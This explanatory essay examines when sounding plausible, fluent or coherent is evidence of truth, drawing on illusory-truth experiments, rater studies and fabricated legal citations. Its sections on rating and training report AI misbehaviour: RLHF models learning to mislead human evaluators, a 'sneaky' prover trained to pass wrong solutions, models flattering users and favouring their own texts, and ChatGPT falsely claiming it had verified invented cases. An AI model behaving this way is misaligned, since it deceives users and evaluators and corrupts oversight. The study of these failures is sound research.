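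In *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* (2015), the psychologist Lisa Fazio and her colleagues tested whether repetition affects people's judgments only when they don't know the answer. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes their second experiment, in which 39 people judged 176 statements. Half of the statements were true, half were ones that most people would know about, and half appeared twice. The statements included "The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", which is true and which most people would know, and "Billy the Kid's last name is Garrett", which is false and which most people wouldn't be able to assess.

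Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how a reader reaches her answer. Let *K* be the probability that she retrieves the relevant knowledge, *F* the probability that she relies on fluency and therefore says "true", and *G* the probability that she says "true" when she is guessing. If she searches her memory first and falls back on fluency only when she finds nothing, she will call a false statement true with probability

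(1 − *K*) × [*F* + (1 − *F*) × *G*].

If fluency comes first, and she searches her memory only when she doesn't rely on it, the probability is

*F* + (1 − *F*) × (1 − *K*) × *G*.

Suppose a reader retrieves the relevant fact 80 per cent of the time, answers "true" on half her guesses, and never relies on fluency for new statements. Under both models she accepts 10 per cent of the new false statements. If repetition raises *F* to 0.2, she accepts 12 per cent of the repeated false statements when knowledge comes first, and 28 per cent when fluency does. The models differ most for a reader who always retrieves the right answer. Repetition can't affect her when knowledge comes first, but she still accepts a fifth of the repeated false statements when fluency does.

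Only the fluency-first model fitted the data from Fazio and colleagues' experiment. Schmidt and Heck tested both models again in three experiments that also varied the proportion of true statements. Their results support the view that repetition makes people worse at telling true statements from false ones. But if people know more about one kind of statement than the other, the results don't rule out the alternative that repetition only makes people more inclined to say "true". Schmidt and Heck also point out that *F* may measure familiarity or something else that repetition affects, rather than ease of processing in particular.

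This is compatible with Richter's results if the quick check against knowledge sometimes fails. The reader in the fluency-first example usually has the right answer available and still rejects most of the repeated falsehoods.

The effect is small, and smaller for news headlines (0.17 standard deviations) than for trivia. Almost all of this research concerns isolated statements. But a generated answer often states a claim at the start and restates it in a closing summary, and Ye and colleagues found no sign that rewording a statement weakens the effect. If their results carry over to longer texts, the summary will make the claim seem slightly more likely to be true without adding any evidence for it. Whether readers could ever reasonably rely on fluency depends on how often statements that are easy to process are true.

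### Ratings of generated text

Raters of generated text have to assess many qualities at once, often in long answers on topics they know little about. Tom Hosking and colleagues, in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), came close to the ideal test by generating outputs with different degrees of assertiveness and complexity. They found that assertive wording distorted raters' annotation of errors, and that raters preferred more assertive outputs overall. The raters' overall scores reflected many kinds of error but gave too little weight to factual mistakes and inconsistency.

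Hosking and colleagues also offer preliminary evidence that training on such preference ratings makes a model's output more assertive.

Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, looked more closely at how raters handle individual criteria. Three evaluators rated answers from four chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, without knowing which chatbot had written which answer. They did this in three rounds, held in separate months. The first round had ten questions about real events, such as the public health problem that "stained" the 2024 Olympics. The second had seven about everyday problems, such as a bus passenger's rights after a delay. For the third, Oliveira and colleagues wrote six questions to mislead the chatbots, including some about events and documents that didn't exist.

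In the first two rounds, the evaluators scored answers from 1 to 5 on separate criteria and explained their scores. Two analysts, who had first rated the answers themselves, compared these explanations with the criteria and found that evaluators had often assessed a quality other than the one they were scoring. In the first round, explanations for correctness scores were sometimes about depth, bias or consistency. Scores for groundedness, or whether an answer is supported by its sources, reflected depth, and scores for relevance reflected any of five other criteria. One evaluator complained that an answer about the Olympics named only one of several health problems, even though the question had asked for one.

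Length and references seem to have impressed the evaluators a great deal. Gemini's answer about bus passengers ran to 1,551 words and LeChat's to 386, but Oliveira and colleagues judged that the longer answer was not correspondingly better. Evaluators tended to treat a large number of references as a sign of credibility, even when the references were irrelevant or their links were broken. They also disagreed with one another. DeepSeek's answer about travelling to a meeting got the lowest score for relevance from one evaluator, a middling score from another and the highest from the third.

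In response to the misleading questions, Gemini described the outcomes of a Brussels summit on AI and democracy that never took place, citing respectable sources on related topics, and LeChat summarised the changes in a UNESCO charter that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly replied that the charter didn't exist, then listed other work by UNESCO in the field. None of the evaluators objected to this list. Oliveira and colleagues count this as a failure to notice speculation, but that seems harsh, because a reader who asks about a charter that doesn't exist may well want to know what UNESCO has done instead.

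The study shows that careful people can misapply a list of criteria, but not how much of the trouble came from the answers' plausibility. All three evaluators belonged to the research team, and the study never varied one quality of an answer while holding the others fixed. The analysts decided what counted as confusion, and some of the criteria overlap. "Depth" is hard to separate from "comprehensiveness", and an out-of-date answer is often incorrect, so an evaluator who marks it down for both hasn't necessarily confused the two. The questions, criteria and rating format also changed between rounds, which makes it difficult to attribute differences between the rounds to growing fatigue or denser answers.

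Oliveira and colleagues also cite an experiment by Steyvers and colleagues (2025), in which users put more trust in answers that contained phrases such as "I am sure". Users also trusted longer answers more, even when those answers were less accurate. These findings and Hosking's are better evidence that style affects judgments of truth, because they don't depend on interpreting the evaluators' remarks.

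### Automated judges

Developers often replace human raters with automated judges, which are quicker and cheaper, don't get tired, and can apply the same criteria to a million answers. But these judges have learned from text in which plausibility and truth usually occur together, because knowledgeable authors tend to write well and get their facts right. A model that predicts such text has had little occasion to learn the difference.

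*Language models, like humans, show content effects on reasoning tasks* tested models on several kinds of problem, including arguments like those about cigarettes. The researchers expected models to accept an argument more readily if its conclusion was believable, and to reject it more readily if it wasn't. They found effects of this kind. This is a problem for anyone who asks a model to check only whether an answer is consistent or well argued, since the believability of the answer's claims may affect its judgment.

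Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested directly whether automated judges can rate different qualities of a text separately. Earlier studies had used the same word for different qualities and described some qualities vaguely, so if a judge mixes up "coherence" and "consistency", the definitions may be at fault. Hu and colleagues therefore sorted 11 common qualities into a hierarchy with clear definitions. They then designed 18 ways of damaging a text, each aimed at a particular quality, and asked people to annotate the damaged texts to check that the damage had the intended effect. The judges still confused the criteria, and damage to one quality lowered ratings that should have stayed the same.

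The pasta notes illustrate how such a test works. An experimenter can damage only the style of the true note by adding spelling mistakes and clumsy phrases. This should lower the ratings for style but leave those for correctness unchanged. To damage only correctness, she can use the false note instead, which should lower the ratings for correctness but not those for style or consistency.

Consistency is harder to damage on its own, since a contradictory text must contain a falsehood. If the experimenter adds "water boils at a higher temperature there" to the true note, she also makes it less correct, and a judge that lowers both ratings has done nothing wrong. She needs to compare this note with a consistent one that contains just as much falsehood, such as the true note with a wrong date added for the building of the cabin. If the judge rates the contradictory note as less correct, it may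 have let consistency affect its rating of correctness. Or it may have caught the error about boiling because the contradiction revealed it, and missed the wrong date because it had no way to check it. The experimenter should give the judge the correct facts to rule out this second explanation.

A human or automated rater that already knows how water boils can hardly separate the plausibility of an explanation's content from its correctness when the explanation is about boiling. A fall in both ratings therefore shows that a rater confuses the two qualities only if they can vary independently for that rater, as style and correctness can for almost everyone.

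It matters how much a judge's rating shifts in response to a quality it should ignore, as well as whether it shifts at all. Suppose a false claim lowers a judge's correctness rating by two points on a five-point scale, and clumsy wording lowers it by a tenth of a point. That judge is good enough for most purposes. If clumsy wording lowers the rating by a full point, a polished false answer can score nearly as high as a clumsy true one. Evans's students would have done badly by this standard, because the quality they were supposed to ignore affected their judgments more than the one they were supposed to assess.

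Both studies of models tested systems that developers have since replaced with much more capable ones. Current models are better at reasoning and recalling facts, so they probably catch more errors, but this doesn't mean they separate the criteria better. A judge that recognises every false claim could still give lower style ratings to the answers that contain them. Anyone who wants separate ratings from a new judge has to repeat the test on it.

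### What helps raters separate the qualities?

General warnings do little to reduce the effect of repetition. In Ye and colleagues' analysis, repetition raised ratings by 0.34 standard deviations when experimenters had warned people before the first reading that some statements might be false, and by 0.44 when they hadn't. The difference was not significant after adjustment for other features of the studies.

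Asking readers to judge truth works much better. When people rated the truth of each statement on first reading it, the later effect of repetition was only 0.10 standard deviations, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect was 0.47 when they only read the statements, and 0.42 when they did something unrelated, such as rating how interesting the statements were. *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust* likewise found no effect when people focused on accuracy. Presumably the question prompts readers to retrieve what they know. But the benefit seems to wear off after about two days, and the question can't help readers who never learned the relevant fact.

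This suggests asking raters about correctness before they assess an answer's style or helpfulness. It is less clear that doing so would improve their ratings of those other qualities. The epistemic Stroop effect suggests that it might make those ratings worse, since a rater who has just judged an answer false will have that in mind when she rates its style.

Telling readers outright that a statement is false has a larger effect. In studies that did so, repetition lowered ratings by 0.18 standard deviations on average. When experimenters gave the correction after people had read all the statements, repetition lowered ratings by 1.12 standard deviations, though that figure rests on only seven estimates. This method depends on an outside check, because someone must first find out that the statement is false.

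Better criteria offer limited help. Hu and colleagues' judges confused qualities even under clear definitions. In their second round, Oliveira and colleagues replaced the names of the criteria with plain questions, but the evaluators still misread the criteria. In the third, the researchers asked only for a yes or no to each kind of error, with a description, and the evaluators still gave quite different reasons for the same verdict. When LeChat answered that no law banned AI in Portuguese public schools, one evaluator called the answer out of date, another called it incomplete, and the third called it off-topic.

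Assigning each criterion to a different rater only partly separates the judgments. Evans and colleagues criticised earlier experiments in which the same people rated both the believability and the validity of an argument, because one rating could influence the other. They had a separate group rate the conclusions for believability and asked the main participants only about validity. Believability still had a large effect on judgments of validity, because the main participants could read the conclusions. Plausibility should likewise affect an automated judge that is asked about each criterion separately but sees the whole answer every time.

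A more thorough division would also limit what each rater sees. Someone checking an argument's logic could see it with letters in place of "cigarettes" and "addictive things", leaving nothing to believe or disbelieve. Someone checking the facts could see a list of short, plainly worded claims, without the confident prose around them or any sign of the answer's length. These experiments didn't measure how much this would help. Preparing the list would also introduce new errors, since whoever writes it from the original answer may misstate a claim or leave one out. Without a source to check the claims against, the fact-checker can only rate how plausible she finds them.

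## When is sounding right evidence of being right?

Smoke is a sign of fire because burning houses give off smoke far more often than other houses do. If every house smoked all day, smoke would tell a passer-by nothing. In the same way, sounding right is a sign of truth only if true claims sound right more often than false ones. The likelihood ratio measures how much more often. Bayes's theorem, a basic result of probability theory, gives the rule for using it:

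posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio.

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The prior odds are the odds before the reader takes the sign into account, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards.

Suppose 70 per cent of the claims a reader meets on some topic are true, so the prior odds are 0.70/0.30, or about 2.33. The reader hears one of these claims from a neighbour. She sounds plausible in 90 per cent of her true claims but only 30 per cent of her false ones, because she often hesitates or misuses a term when she is wrong. If she sounds plausible this time, the likelihood ratio is 0.90/0.30, or 3, so the posterior odds are 7 and the probability that the claim is true rises to 0.875.

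Now suppose the claim comes from a language model, and that 98 per cent of the model's true claims and 90 per cent of its false ones sound plausible. The likelihood ratio is about 1.09, so sounding plausible raises the probability that the claim is true only from 0.70 to about 0.72. Out of 1,000 such claims, 686 true ones and 270 false ones sound plausible, so a reader who believes every plausible-sounding claim believes 956 of them.

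These rates are invented, and the real ones depend on the topic, the system and the reader. The table adds a prior of 0.95 and shows what happens when a claim doesn't sound plausible:

| Source | Prior probability | Probability if it sounds plausible | Probability if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbour | 0.70 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| Model | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.32 |
| Neighbour | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
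| Model | 0.95 | 0.954 | 0.79 |

With a prior of 0.95, a reader can be about 95 per cent confident in the model's plausible claim, but she could have been that confident before she noticed how it was written. The plausibility added less than half a percentage point. She may still credit the prose, because she will remember that the answers sounded convincing and turned out to be true. If she then asks about a topic on which the model is right only half the time, equally convincing prose justifies only 52 per cent confidence.

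When nearly all of a model's claims sound plausible, sounding plausible can't make a claim much more likely to be true. In the example with a prior of 0.70, 956 of every 1,000 claims sound plausible. Even if these included all 700 true claims, only 73 per cent of them would be true. But sounding implausible can be strong evidence that a claim is false. In the same example, 10 per cent of false claims sound implausible, five times the rate for true claims, so an implausible claim is about twice as likely to be false as true. Few claims sound implausible, but the reader has good reason to doubt those that do.

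The likelihood ratio for plausible content also depends on what the reader knows. A physicist finds few false claims about boiling water plausible, so a claim's fit with her beliefs is good evidence that it's true. Plausible style isn't better evidence for a more knowledgeable reader, because the prose is the same whoever reads it.

### When fluency is a good sign

The experiments on repetition suggest that people tend to treat a statement as true when it is easy to process. Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, asked whether people are justified in doing so. They adopted the philosopher Alvin Goldman's account, in which a belief is justified if it comes from a process that mostly produces true beliefs. People process a statement more easily if they have encountered it before. Reber and Unkelbach used Bayes's theorem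 to argue that ease of processing is a reliable cue to truth if most of the statements people have encountered are true.

For example, suppose half the claims a person is judging are true, and she has already seen 40 per cent of the true ones and 10 per cent of the false ones. Then 80 per cent of the claims she has seen are true. If a claim she has seen feels easy 80 per cent of the time, and a new one 40 per cent of the time, then 56 per cent of the true claims and 44 per cent of the false ones feel easy, a likelihood ratio of about 1.27. Fluency is therefore evidence of truth here, but weak evidence, because many claims feel easy for reasons other than her having seen them before.

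Even if most familiar statements are true, familiarity isn't necessarily evidence of truth. Suppose 80 per cent of the claims a reader has seen before are true, but she is reading a reference work in which 90 per cent are. A claim she recognises is then less likely to be true than the average claim in the work. Most of the familiar claims are still true, so a habit of believing them meets Goldman's standard, but this is due to the high proportion of true claims in the work. Familiarity makes a claim more likely to be true only if the claims she has seen before are true more often than the claims she is now judging.

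Generated text weakens the argument in another way. Reber and Unkelbach's cue works because repetition makes a statement easier to process, and people have had reasons to repeat true statements. A language model can put a falsehood that nobody has ever stated into smooth, familiar phrases. The reader's ease then comes from the wording rather than from people having repeated the statement.

### Five ways of judging a source

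Readers have other signs besides style. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, discusses five methods people use to decide whether to believe what they find online, and argues that chatbots frustrate all of them. His main examples come from ChatGPT in 2023, when it mostly answered without looking anything up. Many systems now search for sources and cite them, which affects some of his arguments more than others.

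One method is to rely on authority, believing a claim because it comes from an established source. Magnus denies that a chatbot could be an authority, because it has a model of how people talk but no separate model of the world. For example, a language model trained on everything people have written about chess might play decently for a while and then make an illegal move, or tell an anecdote about Bobby Fischer. Magnus therefore calls a chatbot's output "bullshit" in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, meaning it comes from a process indifferent to truth.

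Magnus considers a counterexample in which a model trained only on records of Othello games developed an internal representation of the board. He replies that in a chatbot, any such representation would be one small part of a model of all discourse, and that other things in the conversation could disrupt it. That may explain why chatbots make strange mistakes, but indifference to truth doesn't by itself make an output poor evidence, because the likelihood ratio depends only on how closely the output varies with the facts. A thermometer's reading is good evidence of the temperature even though a thermometer has no concern for truth, and Magnus himself believes a shop's website when it lists a product as out of stock.

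He also points out that real citation requires someone to consult the sources, which is an ordinary database operation rather than word prediction. Current systems often do perform that operation. Their users can then ask whether the cited source is an authority, rather than whether the system is, but they have to open the source. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, recalls that Google's AI Overview once retrieved an April Fool's story about microscopic bees powering computers and cited it as fact.

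Newer models seem to invent sources much less often. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references* describes an analysis, reported by Nature, of 50 behaviours that researchers documented in language models between late 2022 and late 2025. The analysts put the original prompts to 20 models released since mid-2024. Nearly half of the behaviours had mostly disappeared, and the newer models almost never cited academic sources that don't exist. The analysis appeared in a blog post without peer review. It reused published prompts, so developers may have corrected their models on those prompts in particular. Magnus raises this worry about any bad answer that disappears after public criticism.

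Another method is to judge a source by its style. Someone who writes like a physicist has usually studied physics and learned some facts along the way. The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans distinguish fluency in the language of a field from the ability to contribute to it. In people, the two tend to go together. Magnus argues that training on expert prose separates them, because a model learns the language whether or not its claims are right. Giving the model search doesn't solve this problem, because an answer can read the same whether or not the model searched.

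Readers can also ask whether the content is plausible. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, a label that only a handful of philosophy papers use. ChatGPT replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. Even a reader who knows no philosophy can see that a thesis with Rudner and Douglas in its name isn't named after Popper and Lewis. A reader who notices this has reason to doubt the rest of the answer.

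Magnus thinks that plausible content, by contrast, gives little support to a chatbot's claim. When a person sincerely asserts something plausible, the assertion itself is some evidence for it, because people usually mark their guesses as guesses. In Magnus's view, a chatbot doesn't distinguish between asserting and guessing, so its confident tone is no evidence. Current models hedge more often, and whether their hedging matches their errors is an empirical question. Rejecting implausible claims still works as a test, but it presumably catches fewer errors than it did in 2023, because blatant absurdities are now rarer. The test can also reject truths, as it did for the king of Siam.

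A reader who knows part of a topic can spot-check a source by testing it on what she already knows and, if it does well, trusting it on the rest. This is sensible with a human expert, since it would be a coincidence if the expert's knowledge ran out exactly where the reader's does. When Magnus asked ChatGPT about inductive risk, a much-discussed idea related to the James-Rudner-Douglas thesis, it explained the idea fairly well. Asked next about the thesis itself, it wrote several paragraphs that were often badly wrong. When Magnus asked about the thesis without the earlier questions, it said it had no information, so the good answers had helped produce the bad ones. A system with search depends less on its training, but it does better on topics that good pages cover. A spot check on a popular topic may therefore be little evidence of how reliable a system is on an obscure one.

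The last method is sampling, or believing only what several sources report. Magnus argues that asking several chatbots, or one chatbot several times, is little better than asking once. Agreement among the answers is stronger evidence if their errors are independent. He also wonders why anyone who is going to consult traditional sources would bother with a chatbot. One good reason now is that a system that searches can lead a reader to a source she would have taken hours to find, which she can then judge by the usual methods.

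Magnus doesn't claim to have proved that chatbots can't be trusted, and he allows that other methods, or combinations of these five, might work. His case is strongest for plausible style and weakest for authority, because a system that links each claim to a real page gives the reader something to check.

### Epistemia

False claims can be plausible too, but Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc (2025) argue in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* that plausibility would be a problem even if the claims were true. They use "Epistemia" to mean a condition in which linguistic plausibility replaces evaluation, so that people feel they know something without having judged it.

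Their argument starts with how a model produces text. They describe generation as a random walk on a network whose points are words or fragments of words. The probability of each step depends on the text so far, and nothing in the procedure marks one continuation as true and another as false. They then compare human judgement with this process at seven stages and find a gap at each:

- People begin with perception and a social situation, while models begin with text.
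- People make out objects and intentions, while models cut strings into fragments.
- People draw on remembered events and on a grasp of how things and minds behave, while models draw on statistical associations.
- People have goals and emotions, while models have none.
- People reason about causes, while models rely on correlations.
- People can notice that they are unsure and withhold judgement, while models have to produce an output.
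- People have values and must live with their mistakes, while models have nothing at stake.

The change in how people look for information matters as much to the argument as these gaps. A search engine returned a list of documents that the user had to compare. A generative system combines search, selection and explanation in one finished answer, which makes it easy to skip the comparison. Quattrociocchi and colleagues conclude that Epistemia doesn't depend on error rates and that better models make it worse, because their answers are more persuasive. They regard retrieval and other tools as partial remedies that can even add to a system's unearned authority.

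Several of the claims about models are too strong. Quattrociocchi and colleagues write as though generated text matches the facts only by coincidence, but a model inherits much of the accuracy of the people who wrote its training text. Cappelen and Dever's objection also applies here, since a system that predicts text needn't be *merely* a text predictor. And although a model always has to produce an output, the output can be "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues' work on scoring suggests that models guess so much partly because developers' tests reward guessing. It would take experiments, not a description of the sampling procedure, to determine whether anything inside a model distinguishes true continuations from false ones.

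The claim that accuracy doesn't help is harder to assess. A traveller who looks up a train in a timetable doesn't evaluate anything either, and this doesn't seem to harm her if the timetable is reliable. Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who emphasise accountability, could fairly reply that a railway company corrects the timetable and answers for its errors. But this reply concerns the institutions around a system, not the system's architecture, and a hospital or a law firm could put similar checks around a language model.

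Their point about search still holds despite these objections. A page of search results shows who wrote each document and when, and whether the documents disagree. These signs often have much better likelihood ratios than prose style does. A single fluent answer without sources omits them, leaving the reader to rely on prose style, one of the weakest signs available. Citations restore some of the missing signs if the reader checks the sources.

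It is less certain how many readers believe the false answers. Shao thinks their fluency and authoritative tone may make them persuasive, but says this still needs testing. The experiments by Hosking and by Steyvers give this idea some support. Quattrociocchi and colleagues themselves cite research in which people believed a highly confident eyewitness more than a cautious one, but began to discount the confidence after they had seen it misplaced. Chatbot users might learn to do the same, but only if they find out which answers were wrong.

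### When ratings become the target

Training can change how strongly an answer's plausibility indicates that it is true. If developers reward a model for answers that raters find plausible, the model can earn more reward by being right more often or by making its wrong answers more convincing. If raters can't tell right answers from convincing wrong ones, their ratings will reward both changes.

Suppose a rating is the sum of two independent parts, correctness and polish, that are normally distributed with the same variance. Then an answer rated two points above average is, on average, one point above average in each, so selecting for high ratings improves both. On hard questions, correctness is difficult to improve and difficult for raters to see, so more of the gain will come from polish.

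A model can therefore become more accurate and still mislead its readers more. Suppose that before training, 70 per cent of a model's claims are true, and that 90 per cent of its true claims and 30 per cent of its false ones sound plausible. After training, 80 per cent of its claims are true, but 98 per cent of the true claims and 90 per cent of the false ones sound plausible. For every 1,000 claims the model makes, a reader who accepts all the plausible ones would accept 90 false claims before training and 180 after.

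Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, looked for this effect in models trained on human ratings, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They gave people three to ten minutes to judge whether a model's answers to questions about long passages and solutions to programming problems were correct, then compared the verdicts with the known answers. After training, the models convinced people more often but didn't do the tasks better. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programming problems. Some of the wrong answers about passages contained invented or cherry-picked evidence, and some of the faulty programs passed people's simple tests.

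This study used small models that are long out of date, and its results may not hold up. Researchers who later reviewed its code reported on the forum LessWrong that errors in the set-up had made the training unrealistic. When they corrected one of the experiments, they didn't find the effect. Either way, the incentive to mislead raters is real, but its size under realistic training remains uncertain.

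In *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) found that rewarding a model only for correct answers to school mathematics problems could make its solutions harder for people to check. They call ease of checking "legibility". It is a stricter standard than intelligibility, since a reader may understand every line of a proof without being able to tell quickly whether it works.

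To improve legibility, Kirchner and colleagues trained a small model, the verifier, to predict whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a "helpful" model for correct solutions that the verifier accepted, and a "sneaky" model for incorrect solutions that it accepted. As training went on, people with limited time became better at judging the helpful model's solutions and worse at judging the sneaky model's. Both models were learning to convince the same verifier, but the researchers had the right answers, so they could reward the helpful model only when its solutions were also correct. Most questions people ask a chatbot don't come with a known answer to check against. Training for legibility also limited accuracy, which improved less in the helpful model than in one trained on correctness alone.

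More recent evidence is mixed. Developers now rely much more on answers that a program can check, which removes some of the incentive to polish errors. But in the retest that UA.News describes, newer models approved of users' preferences more often than older ones did, as one would expect if raters like agreement. They also favoured their own texts more strongly over those by people or other models. A model used to judge its own kind of output may therefore reward a familiar style.

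### Fabricated citations in court

A legal citation names the parties and the court, and often gives a volume and page. Until recently, a citation in this form was excellent evidence that the case existed, because few lawyers would risk their careers by inventing one that their opponents could look up. A language model can reproduce the form as a pattern in text, whether or not the case exists. The form therefore became much weaker evidence, but some lawyers continued to trust citations as they always had.

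The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. Charlotin's database of court decisions, *AI Hallucination Cases*, records that the claimant's lawyers used ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. Magnus recounts that one of the lawyers asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it replied that it had confirmed they were in legal databases, which it couldn't consult. When the court asked for the decisions, the lawyers submitted copies that ChatGPT had also written. At each stage they had tested plausible text against more plausible text from the same system. In June 2023 the judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

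Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, counts cases in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. His total was 1,455 on 17 May 2026. By 23 November it was 2,334, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026).

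The number of cases now seems to be falling. Robert reports 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third, and 117 in the fourth up to late November. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. More lawyers may also be checking their citations before they file. Some of the fall may disappear, because the total grew by 879 between May and November, more than the quarterly figures for that period seem to explain. Charlotin has probably been adding older decisions as he finds them, so the latest quarters may still rise.

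Charlotin himself thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. His count can't provide an error rate, since nobody knows how many filings used a language model without trouble. In science, fabricated references can become more common even while models' error rate falls. Korea JoongAng Daily's *False citing* reports a study in The Lancet that found fabricated references in one of every 277 papers in the medical database PubMed in early 2026, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Newer models may hardly ever invent a reference, but many more people now write with models, and some use old ones.

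Search hasn't eliminated the problem either. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) relays a Guardian report that a senior British prosecutor cited an invented precedent, which reportedly came from an AI answer to an internet search. Magesh and colleagues (2025), cited in UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), found that specialised legal tools with retrieval hallucinated at rates of 17 to 33 per cent. These rates are for older versions of the tools and include answers that cite a real case for a point it doesn't support.

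An invented case is the easiest of these errors to catch. Free Law Project, the non-profit for which Hicks writes, offers a program that compares citations with more than 18 million real ones. The program can confirm that a case exists, but not that it supports the argument or is still good law. Hicks describes tests in which even the strongest models sometimes conceded points their client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions that courts had since set aside. The cited cases are real and the briefs can look like ordinary legal writing, so a lawyer has to read the decisions and know her client's case to find these errors.

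## Does agreement within and between outputs make truth more likely?

The lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* took the consistency between ChatGPT's answers as confirmation that its invented cases were real. Agreement might have been good evidence if it had come from independent sources. If two witnesses who have never spoken to each other both describe a burglar with a parrot on his shoulder, the description is probably accurate.

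In a 1946 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*, the American philosopher C. I. Lewis explained why agreement among rather unreliable witnesses can be strong evidence. He imagines several such witnesses independently telling the same story. One report alone does little to confirm the story. But a false witness could have told any of a vast number of stories, so several false witnesses would be very unlikely to tell the same one. Lewis compares this to drawing the only white marble from a very large number, several times in a row. The witnesses' agreement is much easier to explain if they are telling the truth.

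Coherentists apply this kind of reasoning to everything a person believes, holding that a belief is justified if it coheres with the person's other beliefs. In Laurence BonJour's 1985 version, justification belongs primarily to the whole system of beliefs, and a single belief is justified only as part of that system. A system is more coherent if its beliefs support one another in many ways and leave few anomalies unexplained. Most coherentists today think that a belief's truth depends on the world and that coherence is only a sign of truth.

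This theory also faces the objection that falsehoods can be coherent. Olsson (2002), in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?*, remarks that a well-composed novel may be far more coherent than reality. Like Rescher, most coherentists reply by giving a special role to beliefs that are close to experience, such as a person's belief that it's raining when she looks out of the window. A novelist has no such constraint and can make up each sentence to fit the rest. Lewis's witnesses, by contrast, each had their own contact with the events, and nobody adjusted their reports to match.

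A single generated answer, like a novel, can be internally consistent but false. For example, a model that starts with a wrong boiling point will tend to give cooking times that match it.

### Ten possible answers

A small calculation shows when agreement helps. Suppose a question has ten possible answers, all equally likely beforehand, and a source gives the right one 40 per cent of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other nine. A source would have this accuracy if it could reliably answer a third of such questions and picked one of the ten answers at random for the rest.

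An answer from one source is right with probability 0.4. Two independent sources of this kind are both right with probability 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. They are both wrong with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, but they give the same wrong answer in only a ninth of those cases, so they agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.04. They therefore agree with probability 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.20, and when they agree, their answer is right with probability 0.16/0.20 = 0.8.

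If the second source merely copies the first, it always agrees, whether the first is right or wrong, and the probability stays at 0.4. If the sources are independent but each is right only 10 per cent of the time, they are no better than a random choice among the ten answers. They are both right with probability 0.01, and they agree on a wrong answer with probability 0.81/9 = 0.09, so agreement leaves the probability at 0.1. Sources that are worse than random make matters worse when they agree:

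| Sources | One report | Two agreeing reports | Three agreeing reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, each right 40% of the time | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.96 |
| Right 40% of the time, later ones copy the first | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Independent, each right 10% of the time | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Independent, each right 5% of the time | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

Agreement raises the probability of an answer if the sources are independent and each has some credibility. Sources are independent if, once we know whether the answer is right, one source's report gives us no further information about what the other will report. Their reports can still be related, since good witnesses tend to agree because they saw the same thing. Even a source that is wrong 60 per cent of the time has some credibility if its report raises the probability of an answer from 0.1 to 0.4.

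The strength of agreement as evidence also depends heavily on the number of possible answers. On a yes-or-no question, a source that is right 40 per cent of the time is less accurate than a coin toss. If two such sources independently say "yes", the probability that "yes" is correct falls from 0.5 to 0.31. Agreement on an unusual surname is much stronger evidence than agreement on "yes", provided that wrong sources would have given many different surnames.

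Lewis thought that if reports had no credibility to begin with, no amount of agreement would give them any. BonJour thought that Lewis's own witnesses showed the opposite, and that independent agreement could produce justification from nothing. The philosopher Michael Huemer argued in 1997 that BonJour was wrong, and Olsson later proved it more generally. If neither of two reports changes the probability of a claim on its own, each is just as likely whether the claim is true or false. If the reports are also independent, the same is true of the pair, so their likelihood ratio is 1 and the claim's probability stays the same. The table shows this result for sources that are right 10 per cent of the time.

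Huemer has since changed his mind and now prefers a weaker definition of independence, under which agreement among individually worthless reports can raise a claim's probability, although he hasn't shown that it always does. Roche, in *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, defends coherentism differently. He accepts that witnesses need some credibility, but argues that coherentists can accept this too, because they only deny that a belief can be justified without support from other beliefs. This may well save the theory, but a reader with two agreeing outputs still needs some reason to think that either is credible on its own.

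### Is the more coherent story more likely?

In 1994 Peter Klein and Ted Warfield objected that greater coherence can go with a lower probability of truth. In their example, as Olsson summarises it, a detective believes that Mr Dunnit committed a murder, because he had a motive and several credible witnesses say they saw him do it. But another credible witness says he was two hundred miles away at the time. The detective then finds good evidence that Dunnit has an identical twin. Believing in the twin explains the conflicting sighting and makes the detective's beliefs more coherent. But it is also one more belief that could be false, and adding a claim to a set cannot raise the probability that every claim in the set is true.

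Merricks (1995), in *On Behalf of the Coherentist*, accepted their calculation for the whole set of beliefs but argued that a coherentist can care about individual beliefs instead. Adding the twin to the story may make Dunnit's guilt much more likely, even though the longer story has more ways of being false.

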